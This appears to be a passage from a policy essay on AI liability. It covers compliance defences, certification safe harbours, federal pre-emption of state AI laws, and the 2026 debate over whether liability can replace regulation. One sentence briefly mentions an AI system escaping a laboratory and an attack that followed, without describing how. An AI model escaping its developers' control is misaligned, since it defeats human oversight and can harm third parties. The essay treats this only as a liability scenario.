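American courts usually treat obeying a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence to negligence. Kolstad and colleagues wrote in 1987 that no court accepted it as one. Exceptions arise where federal law overrides state claims, as it does for some medical devices.

In many states, violating a safety law without an excuse counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and protect people like the victim. Other states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence. In either case, the victim must still prove that the violation caused the loss. A developer that skipped a required test might lose a case this way, but one that filed an incident report three days late probably would not, unless an earlier warning would have prevented the harm.

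This leaves developers with a reason to do more than the rule requires. If obeying the testing mandate were a complete defence, the developer in the last example would run the tests, owe nothing and leave out the $30 million safeguard. Strict liability would also stop working if the defence applied to it.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give the best argument for a compliance defence. When courts make mistakes, a careful firm may still have to pay damages, and fear of this can discourage firms from making useful products. Safety standards can reduce this problem if firms that meet them face less liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that compliance should sometimes prevent a lawsuit entirely and sometimes only reduce the damages. Their argument is strongest where society gains much more from a product than its maker does.

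California's SB 813 proposed a safe harbour of this kind for AI companies. The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* describes it as a public-private system that would shield companies from liability if they chose to comply. In Ball's similar 2025 framework, private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from tort claims over users' misuse of its models. Developers could choose the easiest of several competing certifiers, so Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

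The protection would not cover civil rights or consumer protection claims. Nor would it cover an escape from a laboratory like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, because no user is involved. But someone harmed by a criminal's use of a certified model might have nobody else to sue.

A legislature could instead presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let victims prove otherwise. A victim who showed that the developer had rejected a cheap and effective safeguard could still win.

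Weil makes a similar objection to copying the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap. Officials knew which rules would make a nuclear plant safe, though he says those rules almost entirely stifled the industry. No regulator can yet write such rules for very capable AI, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to keep bearing the risk of a catastrophe.

### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

A valid federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. It can affect liability as well as rules, because most American tort law comes from the states. A federal "ceiling" would prevent states from being stricter than Congress, while a "floor" would let them add protections.

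Congress has not yet passed a general law pre-empting state AI laws. The main attempts so far have come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

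The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and an agency can override one only if Congress has given it the authority. But pressure from Washington may influence states even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over Colorado's law. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC says the change removed many safety and testing requirements.

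Support for a ceiling has weakened in Congress. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading laboratories would have faced audits twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

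The FRONTIER Act, from the same two representatives, is narrower. The only new state duties for developers it would bar are those on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill preserves laws that apply generally, as well as rules for deployers and users. Ordinary negligence claims would therefore probably survive. In November, Trahan published a revised outline that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

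Courts may find it hard to decide whether a state law is more protective than a federal one. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than a 15-day one, but an audit requirement is harder to compare with strict liability. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after Democrats take control of Congress in January, though a federal standard may follow. For now, the state laws on frontier models and state tort law remain in place.

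### Liability as a reason to do without rules

In September 2026, several prominent investors argued that liability made new regulation unnecessary. The dispute began when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and asked for an antitrust exemption so they could coordinate. David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that they were free to slow down without any favours. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted product liability and market pressure to discipline the companies. He told them to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability.

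Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, took a similar position in an interview that Sacks shared. He was mainly concerned about who would write the rules, and warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*). Lonsdale has a small investment in Anthropic, so he was criticising a company whose success benefits him.

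The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that companies should pay for the harm they cause, but called the choice between liability and regulation false. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that commercial aviation has both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, drugs and finance also combine government standards with verification, incident reports and liability. The investor Mark Cuban asked who would pass new liability laws for AI or work out how to apply existing ones.

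Marcus had made the same case to the Senate in 2023. Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies instead of creating an agency, because industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more. Hawley has since come to support both liability and regulation.

Marcus is more convincing on whether regulation and liability can coexist. Sacks objects to an approval process that replaces liability, but a testing mandate without a compliance defence would leave liability in place. The $2 billion developer example also shows why liability may not be enough. But Marcus goes too far in saying that liability is pointless without the right regulation, since existing negligence law already gives companies some reason to take care.

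The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. According to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of his Bloomberg interview, Sacks also said he could accept limited transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent. That position would allow rules like those in the state disclosure laws, but not licensing.

Lonsdale's concern about capture remains, and some critics of the industry share it. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies want their own regulator, antitrust immunity and pre-emption of state laws in order to escape ordinary law. Her argument, unlike Lonsdale's, is mainly a reason to keep state law and liability alongside any new regulator.

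### What combining instruments can cost

If the state uses both liability and a tax, it can charge a developer twice for the same risk. Suppose a developer that can pay $10 billion faces strict liability and a tax on the full expected harm. After testing, it expects to pay $100 million in damages and another $100 million in tax. If it stood to gain $250 million from the system, it would abandon it, although releasing it would leave society $50 million better off. Weil's punitive damages would cause the same problem if the state also taxed the risk of the catastrophe they are meant to cover.

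Taxing only the uncovered harm avoids this, but officials would have to know how much victims are likely to collect. If victims of the $2 billion developer had only a 50% chance of winning, its expected damages would be $10 million, and the right tax would be $90 million. If a change in the law of evidence then made it easier for victims to win, that tax would be too high.

Two instruments can also push a company in opposite directions. A reporting law requires developers to describe their failures candidly, while the threat of lawsuits discourages them from looking for any, as Ramakrishnan warns. Aviation law partly solves this problem by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages cases, while letting victims use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could keep the regulator's analysis out of evidence while still letting people harmed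 by a developer use its logs.

Small firms suffer most from overlapping rules because much of the cost does not depend on a company's size. If compliance with several laws cost $2 million a year, a developer with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up with $5 million could not afford it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's complaint that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover much smaller firms, because it classifies any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier. Liability can also deter small firms. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *a guide to crafting a liability regime* that founders will build fewer general-purpose tools if they face crippling fines for what other people do with them. The firm invests in such start-ups, so it would benefit from lighter rules.

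Exempting small firms from every duty would exempt the companies that liability deters least. A legislature could instead base the duties on what a system can do. A start-up that uses an established model to summarise documents might face only ordinary negligence law, while one that builds a model capable of serious cyberattacks would have to test and insure that model, whatever the start-up's revenue. Regulators could also accept one set of test results and incident reports for several laws, which would cut the cost of compliance without weakening any duty.
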